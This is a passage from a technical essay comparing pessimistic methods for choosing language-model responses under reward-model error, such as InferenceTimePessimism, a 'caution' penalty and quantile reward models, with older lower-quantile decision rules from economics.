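against the comparator, once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$. The first term shrinks as it becomes more likely that the samples include a response as good as the comparator's. The second grows as best-of-n finds more of the reward model's errors.

The best $n$ is of order $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a loss of order $(RC\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. With $R = 1$, $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two expressions are about 0.12 and 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no choice of $n$ brings the loss of best-of-n down to order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. Best-of-n does reach that order if the comparator makes no response much more probable than the reference policy does, which is a stronger condition than a small $C$. Even then, the developer has to pick $n$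 without knowing the coverage or the error, and both differ from prompt to prompt.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the restraint with a separate number $\beta$. It aims for the distribution that maximizes the estimated reward minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. That distribution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta}\right\}.$$

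The method sets the cutoff $c(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It drops responses that score below the cutoff. For the rest, it multiplies the original probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score. No response becomes more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as probable as before.

To sample from this distribution, the algorithm first scores $n$ responses and finds the cutoff at which the factors average 1. It then goes through a batch of responses in order and accepts each one above the cutoff with probability $(\hat r - c)/(R - c)$. It returns the first response that it accepts. (If it accepts none, it returns one more random sample.)

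Suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of response, and the reward model gives the rarest kind the maximum score of 1. The table shows how often each method returns each kind, assuming an accurate cutoff and enough samples.

| Score | Share of samples | Best-of-10,000 | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 9.99% | 37% | 28% | 99.5% |
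| 1.0 | 0.01% | 63% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

With $\beta = 0.01$, the algorithm accepts a response after about 50 attempts on average, so it seldom reaches the rare high-scoring response, however many samples are available. This protects the user if the high score is an error, but it also means the user almost never sees the rare response if it really is the best.

A KL penalty allows exponentially larger factors, so it would be much harder to apply this way. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the same procedure could need about 22,000 samples with a KL penalty, while it needs a small multiple of ten with a chi-squared penalty.

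Once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $R/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor, the loss has the same bound as with a chi-squared penalty in training, up to constants, and the best $\beta$ again reduces it to the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. Because this bound does not depend on $n$, Huang and colleagues call the method *scaling-monotonic*. The name is slightly too strong because, as they note, accuracy can still fall as $n$ grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, though it can't fall below that level.

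### When the restraint helps

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers. They sampled about 20,000 responses per question and drew smaller sets from these. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single sample, for Mistral 7B, an open language model. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism could use up to that many.

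| Reward model | GSM8K, restrained | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, restrained | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +4 | −12 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +25 | +22 | +46 | +47 |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +57 | +58 | +130 | +133 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53 | +64 | +91 | +102 |

The restraint prevented serious harm with the weakest reward model but reduced accuracy with the largest. Across all policies and tasks, the restrained method beat best-of-n in 10 of 11 cases with OASST and tied in the other, but with ArmoRM it lost in 7 of 11. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the restrained method, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case while $n$ stayed at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that the two perform similarly when $n$ is well chosen.

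They suspect this is because each answer is either right or wrong. If the comparator picks evenly among the correct answers, the stronger coverage condition requires no more than the weaker one, so best-of-n should already be close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage when answers can vary in quality by degree, as when a grader also checks each step of a proof, but leave testing this to later work.

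### Penalizing unusual responses one by one

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that restraining the whole distribution treats all rare, high-scoring responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their method, *caution*, subtracts a separate penalty from each response's score. It reverses an idea from online learning, where an agent trains one network to predict the output of another and explores where the prediction error is large, since a large error suggests an unfamiliar situation. Caution instead avoids responses with a large prediction error.

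The developer freezes the reward model and takes its internal features after an early layer, the tenth in the main experiments. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these features on typical responses, which the language model writes itself. This step needs prompts but no human labels. At selection time, the method computes the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, and returns the response with the highest value of

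$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ stands for the reward model's features and $P$ for the prediction. The extra computation is about as much as scoring the response once more.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

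| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced the loss of accuracy at large $n$. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues emphasize a larger improvement, 15.5%, which compares the penalized score at its best $n$ with the reward model at 512. With both methods at their best $n$, the penalty adds 3.3 points on GSM8K and about one point on each of the other two benchmarks, where the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence is also limited to one language model and mainly one reward model.

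### Why the penalty works better alone

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the rule that performed best ignored the reward model's score and returned the response with the smallest penalty, which is the one that looks most like the model's typical output. A small penalty isn't evidence that a response is good. Choosing by the penalty alone amounts to imitation, as does the LCB rule when its margins are extremely wide.

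Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model fails on problems much harder than those it was trained for, so its score does more harm than good. That is plausible, but their examples point to a more specific cause, the format of the responses. The prompt told the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. Among 1,000 responses to one problem, the response the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and that the penalty helps by removing those in the wrong format.

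The reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also looks like a formatting problem. Many of these tasks are multiple choice, so random guesses in a readable format would score much higher. A useful control would discard every response without a properly formatted answer and then run plain best-of-n. If this did as well as caution, the gain from caution would have little to do with uncertainty about rewards.

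The design gives further reasons not to read the penalty as a confidence margin. The predictor does not use the human comparisons, so collecting more of them for the same features would make the reward more certain without shrinking the penalty. Training a better predictor shrinks the penalty but adds no information about what people prefer. In the experiments, larger predictors halved the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that these predictors reproduced the features of unusual responses too well.

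The penalty depends on more than general novelty. When the predictor had to match a network with random weights instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. The reward model's features evidently capture differences that matter for these tasks. This result doesn't show that larger prediction errors correspond to larger errors in the reward.

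### A theorem for linear rewards

Yu and colleagues prove that caution outperforms best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of a few of them. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. The predictor trains only on examples whose irrelevant features are zero, so its error on a new response measures how large that response's irrelevant features are. With enough samples, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the reward it obtains approaches 100% of the best achievable.

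In this setting, however, best-of-n never gets worse as $n$ grows. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score have equal variance, best-of-n gets 71% of the best achievable reward at every $n$ above 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the fall in accuracy that caution is supposed to prevent.

The number of samples needed can also be impossibly large. Suppose every feature has variance 1, and the reward model gives the same weight to one relevant and one irrelevant feature. With 512 samples, the best response has an average value of 3.04, and best-of-n averages 2.15. Caution with $\lambda = 1$ gets at least 2.8 if there are no other irrelevant features, but only about 1.9 if there are 999 more that the reward model ignores, because the penalty then mostly measures features unrelated to the error.

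The assumption about the predictor's training data doesn't match the experiments either, where the predictor learned from the language model's own responses, the same kind it later evaluated. In the linear setting, such a predictor would learn the irrelevant features too, and the penalty would be zero for every response. In practice the method relies on the predictor being imperfect, which the theorem does not cover.

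### Setting the strength, and what it costs

On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 76.0% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 81.0% at $\lambda = 0.8$, then fell to 79.8% at $\lambda = 1$. In these tests $\lambda$ is evidently a mixing weight, since the reward model's score has no weight at $\lambda = 1$. The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning. Results on their other two datasets weaken this conclusion, because the penalty alone ($\lambda = 1$) did best on both, and on BigBench-Hard it was twice as accurate as the combined score at 512 samples.

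To tune $\lambda$ or $\beta$, a developer needs problems of the same kind with known answers. The developer could also use these problems to find the $n$ at which plain best-of-n performs best, so a fair comparison should tune $n$ as carefully as the penalty. Without such problems, $\beta$ is easier than $\lambda$ to set by judgement, because no response's probability can increase by more than a factor of $1 + R/\beta$.

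That limit hurts performance when good answers are rare. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem in one of 1,000 attempts. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, InferenceTimePessimism returns a correct solution at most 1.1% of the time once it has enough samples to approximate its target distribution. With a reliable reward model, best-of-5,000 would return one 99% of the time. Caution has no such fixed limit, but if most attempts fail in similar ways, the predictor may score a correct solution as unusual, and a large $\lambda$ will then cause it to be rejected. Before using either penalty, a developer should check how often correct responses to hard problems are unusual.

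## How these methods differ from choosing by a lower quantile

Economists proposed ranking investments by a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation decades before anyone applied pessimism to offline reinforcement learning. For a normal distribution, the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations is the 10th percentile, so ranking by it is a *lower-quantile rule*, which ranks options by a low percentile of a distribution instead of by its mean. Whether pessimism is the same rule depends on which distribution the percentile comes from. It can be the distribution of the outcomes an option might produce, or of someone's beliefs about the option's average outcome.

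### Rules about outcomes

A. D. Roy proposed one of the first of these rules in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*, an article in Econometrica (1952). His investor wants to avoid ending up below some disaster level $d$, and chooses the portfolio with the smallest probability of doing so. Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, explain that Chebyshev's inequality made this rule usable. For a return $R$ with mean $\mu > d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the inequality gives

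$$P(R \le d) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-d)^2}.$$

An investor who knows only the mean and standard deviation can therefore maximize $(\mu-d)/\sigma$. If the mean is 5%, the standard deviation 2% and the disaster level −1%, the probability of disaster is at most 11%. If returns are normally distributed, it is only 0.13%. The bound in the LCB rule is similarly loose because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's rule to returns that are not normally distributed. For normal returns, the adapted version equals the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation.

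Safety-first can favour a gamble. Suppose an investor needs 10 to survive and can have either a certain 9 or a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. Minimizing the probability of disaster means taking the gamble, because 9 and 0 are both failures. Jansen et al. suggest that it may be better to treat all returns below the survival level as equally risky. *Roy's safety-first portfolio principle in financial risk management of disastrous events* also requires expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level, a condition that neither option here would meet.

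Kataoka (1963), in *A Stochastic Programming Model*, reversed the problem. He fixed the probability $\alpha$ and looked for the portfolio $x$ with the highest level that its return $R_x$ falls below no more often than that:

$$\max_{x,\,d}\; d \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(R_x \le d) \le \alpha.$$

Choosing by a lower quantile means maximizing the $\alpha$-quantile of the return for some small $\alpha$. For normal returns with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this means maximizing $\mu - z\sigma$, where $z$ is 1.28 for $\alpha = 10\%$.

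Baumol (1963), in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*, proposed looking at $E - K\sigma$, where $E$ is the expected value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $K$ is a constant. He objected to treating the standard deviation as the risk, because an investment with a large one can still be safe if its expected value is high enough. For example, at $K = 2$, an investment with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 has a floor of 14, whereas one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a floor of 3. The formula and the term "confidence limit" resemble an LCB, but Baumol's $\sigma$ describes how much the investment's future value varies, and no amount of past data removes that variation.

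Economists later studied quantiles as a general theory of choice. Manski (1988), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, considered people who maximize a quantile of utility instead of its expected value. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derived this behaviour from axioms about preferences. Maximizing the lowest quantile means judging each option by its worst outcome, and maximizing the highest means judging it by its best. A quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes. A diner who can only sort lunches into bad, fair and good can find the 10th-percentile lunch, but she would need to give the lunches numbers to calculate an average.

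### Rules about unknown parameters

A second family of rules applies when the decision-maker doesn't know some facts, such as the odds of a gamble. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) evaluates a procedure for turning data into decisions by its largest expected loss over all possible states of the world. Xiao and colleagues applied this minimax standard to regret, the loss relative to the best action, and found that optimism does about as well as pessimism. This standard therefore doesn't imply that one should choose the action with the best worst case after seeing the data.

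The rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) is closer to pessimism. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions instead of one, and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. In one urn, half the balls are red, and in another, between 30% and 70% are. The bet is worth 5 with the first urn and 3 with the second, so the decision-maker prefers the urn with known odds. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion* to distinguish it from a dislike of risk, since both bets are risky.

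Pessimistic MLE has the same form, with the plausible reward functions as its set. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's preferences and show that those preferences imply some set of distributions. They don't say how the set should shrink as the person collects data, whereas a confidence set comes with a formula for how it shrinks.

Delage and Mannor (2010) come closest of all in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They describe the unknown rewards and transition probabilities, $\theta$, by a probability distribution, and choose the policy $\pi$ that solves

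$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\theta\big(V^\pi_\theta \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $V^\pi_\theta$ is the policy's expected total reward if the parameters are $\theta$. This expectation averages over randomness in the outcomes, so the percentile reflects uncertainty only about the parameters. The percentile serves as a lower bound on a policy's value, and it was used this way ten years before Jin and colleagues' paper on pessimistic value iteration.

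### Two options that separate the rules

Suppose option A pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and option B always pays 4. The decision-maker knows what B pays and has seen 10,000 payouts from A, which average 5. The standard deviation of A's payouts is 5, but the standard error of their average is $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$.

| Value used for ranking | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of outcomes (Kataoka) | 0 | 4 | B |
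| Mean minus two standard deviations of outcomes (Baumol) | −5 | 4 | B |
| Worst average if A's odds could be anything | 0 | 4 | B |
| 10th percentile of belief about the average (Delage and Mannor) | 4.94 | 4 | A |
| Mean minus two standard errors (LCB) | 4.90 | 4 | A |

The outcome rules reject A because half of its payouts are zero. The LCB rule accepts A because its average payout is almost certainly above 4. With only 16 observations and the same average, A's standard error would be 1.25 and its lower bound 2.5, so the LCB rule would also choose B. It switches to A after 100 observations, whereas the outcome rules choose B no matter how much data there is.

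In the outcome rules, the percentile reflects the decision-maker's preferences. Someone who ranks by the 60th percentile picks A, and someone who ranks by the 10th picks B, even when both know the odds exactly. By contrast, the failure probability $\delta$ of a confidence bound affects the choice only while the data are limited.

(Baumol's floor for A is −5, although A never pays less than 0. The same formula would reject a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 10%, because its mean of 1 minus two standard deviations is also −5. A quantile can't rank an option below another that never pays more. Pav's version of Roy's rule avoids such mistakes too.)

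The two kinds of rule give nearly the same answer when someone uses a choice many times and cares about the average. Over 100 uses of A, the 10th percentile of the average payout is 4.4, so an outcome rule applied to the average also picks A. As the number of uses grows, luck averages out and the only uncertainty left is about A's true mean. Rostek's theory allows for this, because its quantiles come from a person's own beliefs, which can include uncertainty about the odds. An office manager who signs a standing order for a year's lunches can therefore use an outcome quantile of the yearly average and get nearly the same answer as from a confidence bound, unless she is worried about the worst lunch of the year.

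Outcome rules also fail when data is scarce, this time because they are not cautious enough. Suppose the noodle bar's four ratings are all 0.9, while the pizzeria's 400 ratings average 0.6 and have a 10th percentile of 0.4. Ranking by the recorded 10th percentile picks the noodle bar, which the LCB rule rejected. Kataoka's problem assumes the distribution is known, so it doesn't protect against this error.

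Someone worried about both bad outcomes and scarce data can combine the two ideas by computing a lower confidence bound on a quantile. The lowest of $n$ independent ratings is at or below the true 10th percentile with probability at least $1 - 0.9^n$. This probability is 34% for four ratings and reaches 95% at 29. A developer can also apply the ideas in sequence. Yin and colleagues point out that traders still have to test a learned strategy on past data before using it, and such a test can measure how the strategy performs on bad days as well as on average.

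### Translating reward penalties into percentiles

A confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a valid bound for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of datasets, whatever the truth is. A posterior percentile describes what someone should believe after seeing one dataset, given a prior. The two are equal for a single estimate with a normal error of known size and a flat prior, so in that case the sample mean minus two standard errors is the 2.3rd percentile of the posterior for the true mean.

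The translation is less exact for Hoeffding's inequality. In the earlier example with three caterers, each bound had a failure probability of 3.3%, but the margin is 2.6 standard errors even if the ratings vary as much as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, and that corresponds to the 0.5th percentile.

For reward model ensembles, the percentile that the lowest score corresponds to depends on what the members' scores represent. If five scores are independent draws from a normally distributed belief about a response's reward, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, near the 12th percentile. But if each score is the true reward plus an independent error, the average of the five is more accurate than any one of them, so the minimum is much more pessimistic. If the members share most of their errors, the minimum is much less pessimistic.

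| What the five scores are | Uncertainty about the reward | Percentile at 1.16 below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the belief about the reward | 1 | 12th |
| True reward plus independent errors | 0.45 | 0.5th |
| True reward plus errors with correlation 0.9 | 3.0 | 35th |

The middle column is in units of the standard deviation of the scores around their expected mean, and the prior is again flat. In the last row, worst-case optimization is barely more cautious than using the mean. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these cases applies, so we can't know which percentile Coste and colleagues' policies maximized.

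The minimum also varies a lot from one response to another. Even in the first row, where five draws represent the belief correctly, the lowest score has a 90% chance of falling between about the 1st and 45th percentiles. Two responses with the same uncertainty can therefore receive very different penalties.

A penalty based on the variance doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. For a normal distribution, subtracting $\lambda\sigma^2$ puts the result $\lambda\sigma$ standard deviations below the mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that is the 46th percentile for a response with $\sigma = 0.2$, the 31st for $\sigma = 1$ and the 2nd for $\sigma = 4$. The rule is nearly neutral when uncertainty is small and very pessimistic when it is large. A developer may want this, since a large disagreement often means that a response is far from the comparisons. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation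 keeps the percentile fixed for normal distributions.

Hahami and colleagues suggest a quantile-based rule, such as *conditional value at risk*, for rewards with heavy tails, where their own formula is unstable. Conditional value at risk is the average of the values below a given quantile. It requires larger ensembles, because five scores are too few to distinguish the worst 10% of a distribution from the worst 20%. With 20 members, the worst 10% would be the two lowest scores.

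### What the newer methods add

The LCB rule's margins are wide enough for all the bounds to hold at once, but margins set by a fixed percentile for each option may be too narrow for that. Suppose ten equally good options have equally precise, normally distributed estimates. Subtracting 1.28 standard errors from each estimate gives a lower bound that holds with probability 90%. But the option with the highest lower bound is the one whose estimate has the most favorable error, and its bound exceeds its true value 65% of the time. Subtracting 2.33 standard errors reduces this to just under 10%.

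A percentile of belief needs no such correction if the prior is right, because the belief about each option already takes all the data into account and remains correct whichever option the decision-maker selects. The prior that favours no value is badly wrong in this example because it treats enormous differences between the options as more likely than small ones. A realistic prior would pull the estimates towards one another, which corrects their size rather than deliberately underestimating them. Joint validity therefore matters to people who don't trust their prior. Scheffé's *A Method for Judging All Contrasts in the Analysis of Variance* (1953) already used an ellipsoid to give jointly valid intervals for every weighted difference between group averages. Pessimistic MLE uses an ellipsoid in essentially the same way to bound every policy.

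The guarantee against any comparator that the data cover is stronger evidence that these methods are new. Choosing by a quantile of outcomes cannot provide it. In the two-option example, the 10th-percentile rule loses an average of one point per use, however well the data cover A. Delage and Mannor's rule can have the guarantee, because the three-line proof for single actions works for any valid lower bound, but one would first have to show that the percentile of belief is a valid bound for every policy. Jin, Rashidinejad and their colleagues built bounds with this property and worked out what they imply about coverage. A lower quantile alone does not show that data on one good policy are enough.

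Quantiles are harder to combine across time steps than averages, because the quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each step's estimated reward has an independent, normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The 10th percentile of belief about the total is 0.41 below the estimate. Adding up the 10th percentiles of the ten steps gives 1.28 below the estimate, which is about the 0.003rd percentile of the total. Pessimistic value iteration is overcautious in this way, but it can work backwards one step at a time. Delage and Mannor take the percentile of the total, which is less cautious but often harder to compute. They found an efficient solution for normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards, and showed that some other versions of the problem are intractable.

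Planning against the worst case one step at a time is also older than pessimistic value iteration. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, work backwards from the last step and assume the worst plausible transition probabilities at each step. The article on disastrous events also gives a sequential version of safety-first by studying Roy's rule in continuous time. Jin and colleagues added the proof that the resulting loss depends only on the uncertainty along the comparator's path.

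The older rules are harder to apply to rewards learned from human comparisons. Kataoka's rule uses returns measured in money, but a percentile of a reward learned from comparisons has no meaning without a reference. Bounding the difference from a reference resembles Scheffé's method for group averages, but Zhu and colleagues had to derive the bound from choices between pairs instead of measured values. Outcome quantiles, however, require only that outcomes can be ordered. If people sorted each policy's responses into bad, fair and good, a developer could choose a policy by its 10th-percentile response without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula that turns choices into numbers.

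Scaling to large networks is the addition with the least theory behind it. Ensembles and last-layer formulas can estimate the uncertainty of a network with billions of parameters, and none of the older rules included a method for this. But the resulting bounds no longer hold with a known probability. Developers choose $\lambda$ by experiment or judgement, much as Baumol left the choice of $K$ to the investor.

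### Quantile reward models

Some recent reward models more closely resemble rules that choose by a lower quantile of outcomes. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and policy training puts extra weight on the low end. Dorka states that he models aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between people who find a response excellent and people who find it poor.

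"Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF" starts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on comparisons and freezes it. It then trains linear models on the frozen model's features to predict every fifth percentile, from the 5th to the 95th, of the scores for 19 attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. Comparisons don't provide enough information to do this, so it uses datasets with absolute scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss weights overestimates and underestimates according to the percentile being predicted. For the 10th percentile, a prediction that is too high adds 0.9 to the loss per unit of error, and one that is too low adds 0.1. The total loss is smallest when about 10% of the scores lie below the prediction.

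A second network, trained on comparisons, takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. Each percentile of the overall score is the weighted sum of the attributes' scores at that percentile. This is correct only if the attributes rise and fall together. Suppose half of the raters give an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every rater's overall score is 0.5, but Dorka's method predicts that half of the raters give the answer 0 and half give it 1.

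It is also unclear how much of the predicted spread comes from disagreement between raters. Two responses can have similar features but different quality, and the linear models then predict a wide range for both, even if every rater agrees about each one. A better network would reduce this part of the spread, so the spread is partly epistemic. Dorka suggests future work on training with the raw, conflicting labels of several annotators, which would help separate this part from disagreement between raters.

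For policy training, Dorka replaces the average reward by the utility

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the predicted distribution and a larger $\lambda$ gives low rewards more weight. Hahami and colleagues describe him as optimizing the lower quantiles, but this utility uses all 19 of them. For single responses, it gives the same ranking as Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The same mathematics can therefore serve either purpose, depending on whether the distribution describes people's ratings or the developer's ignorance.

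Suppose half of readers would rate a pun 1 and the other half 0, and everyone would rate a plainer joke 0.45. Under the exponential utility with $\lambda = 1$, the pun has the same utility as a certain reward of 0.38, so the plainer joke scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pun is valued at 0.49 and scores higher. A rule based on the 10th percentile values the pun at 0. If only 9% of readers rated the pun 0, its 10th percentile would be 1 and those readers' ratings would not affect its score, whereas the exponential utility with $\lambda = 1$ would value it at 0.86. For a developer who wants to avoid very bad responses, the exponential utility is the more sensible choice.

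On RewardBench, the quantile reward model scored 91.2. The model it started from scored 83.6, and ArmoRM, which predicts a single number per attribute, scored 90.8. The quantile model beat ArmoRM by only 0.4 points, so most of its improvement over the starting model probably comes from the attribute data, which ArmoRM also uses.

Dorka then trained two policies on a public set of assistant prompts, one with the average reward and one with the utility. The policy trained with the utility had higher predicted rewards at the 5th to 25th percentiles and about the same average. He concludes that it produces fewer extremely poor responses. The evidence for this is weak, because the same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the result, so overoptimization could produce the same improvement. A convincing test would have several people rate each response and count how many responses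 receive very low ratings.

The method isn't designed to prevent overoptimization. All 19 percentiles come from the same frozen features, so if a fabricated citation has the features of a real one, every percentile will be too high. The percentiles also don't spread further apart just because a response is unlike the training data. In the earlier example of an English and a Welsh joke, an uncertainty penalty should apply only to the unfamiliar Welsh one. Dorka's utility would penalize the English one if readers disagreed about it, which is correct if the developer wants to avoid jokes that many people dislike.

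### How much of this is new

The argument that pessimism is an old rule renamed is largely right about the decision criterion. Delage and Mannor proposed choosing a policy by a low percentile of belief about its expected value, and Gilboa and Schmeidler described choosing by the worst case over a set of plausible models. For a single normal estimate, the numbers agree exactly. Xiao and colleagues mention that the LCB rule is also called "distributionally robust choice" and a risk-averse strategy. The second name is misleading, because the LCB rule will select option A, a coin toss between 0 and 10, once it has enough data.

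The argument is weak when applied to the reason for using the rule. Roy, Kataoka and Baumol designed their rules for an investor who dislikes bad outcomes. An office manager who cares only about the average lunch has no use for those rules, but she can still choose badly by picking the caterer with the highest estimate, and the LCB rule limits how much she loses by doing so. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory doesn't cover her either, since it describes people who dislike unknown odds, and she would accept unknown odds if they gave better lunches on average. She is pessimistic because the rule guarantees a limit on her loss, and most of the theory of that guarantee dates from 2020 onwards.

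This makes the claim to novelty strongest for problems with counts or fixed features, where one can prove that the bounds hold. With a neural reward model and a hand-picked $\lambda$, nobody can prove this, and the method again subtracts a constant times a standard deviation. It still differs from Baumol's criterion if the standard deviation measures a lack of data. Developers can check this by retraining the uncertainty estimate on four times as many comparisons of the same kind. For responses that the comparisons cover, a penalty for lack of data should fall by about half, while a penalty for disagreement between people should stay about the same.
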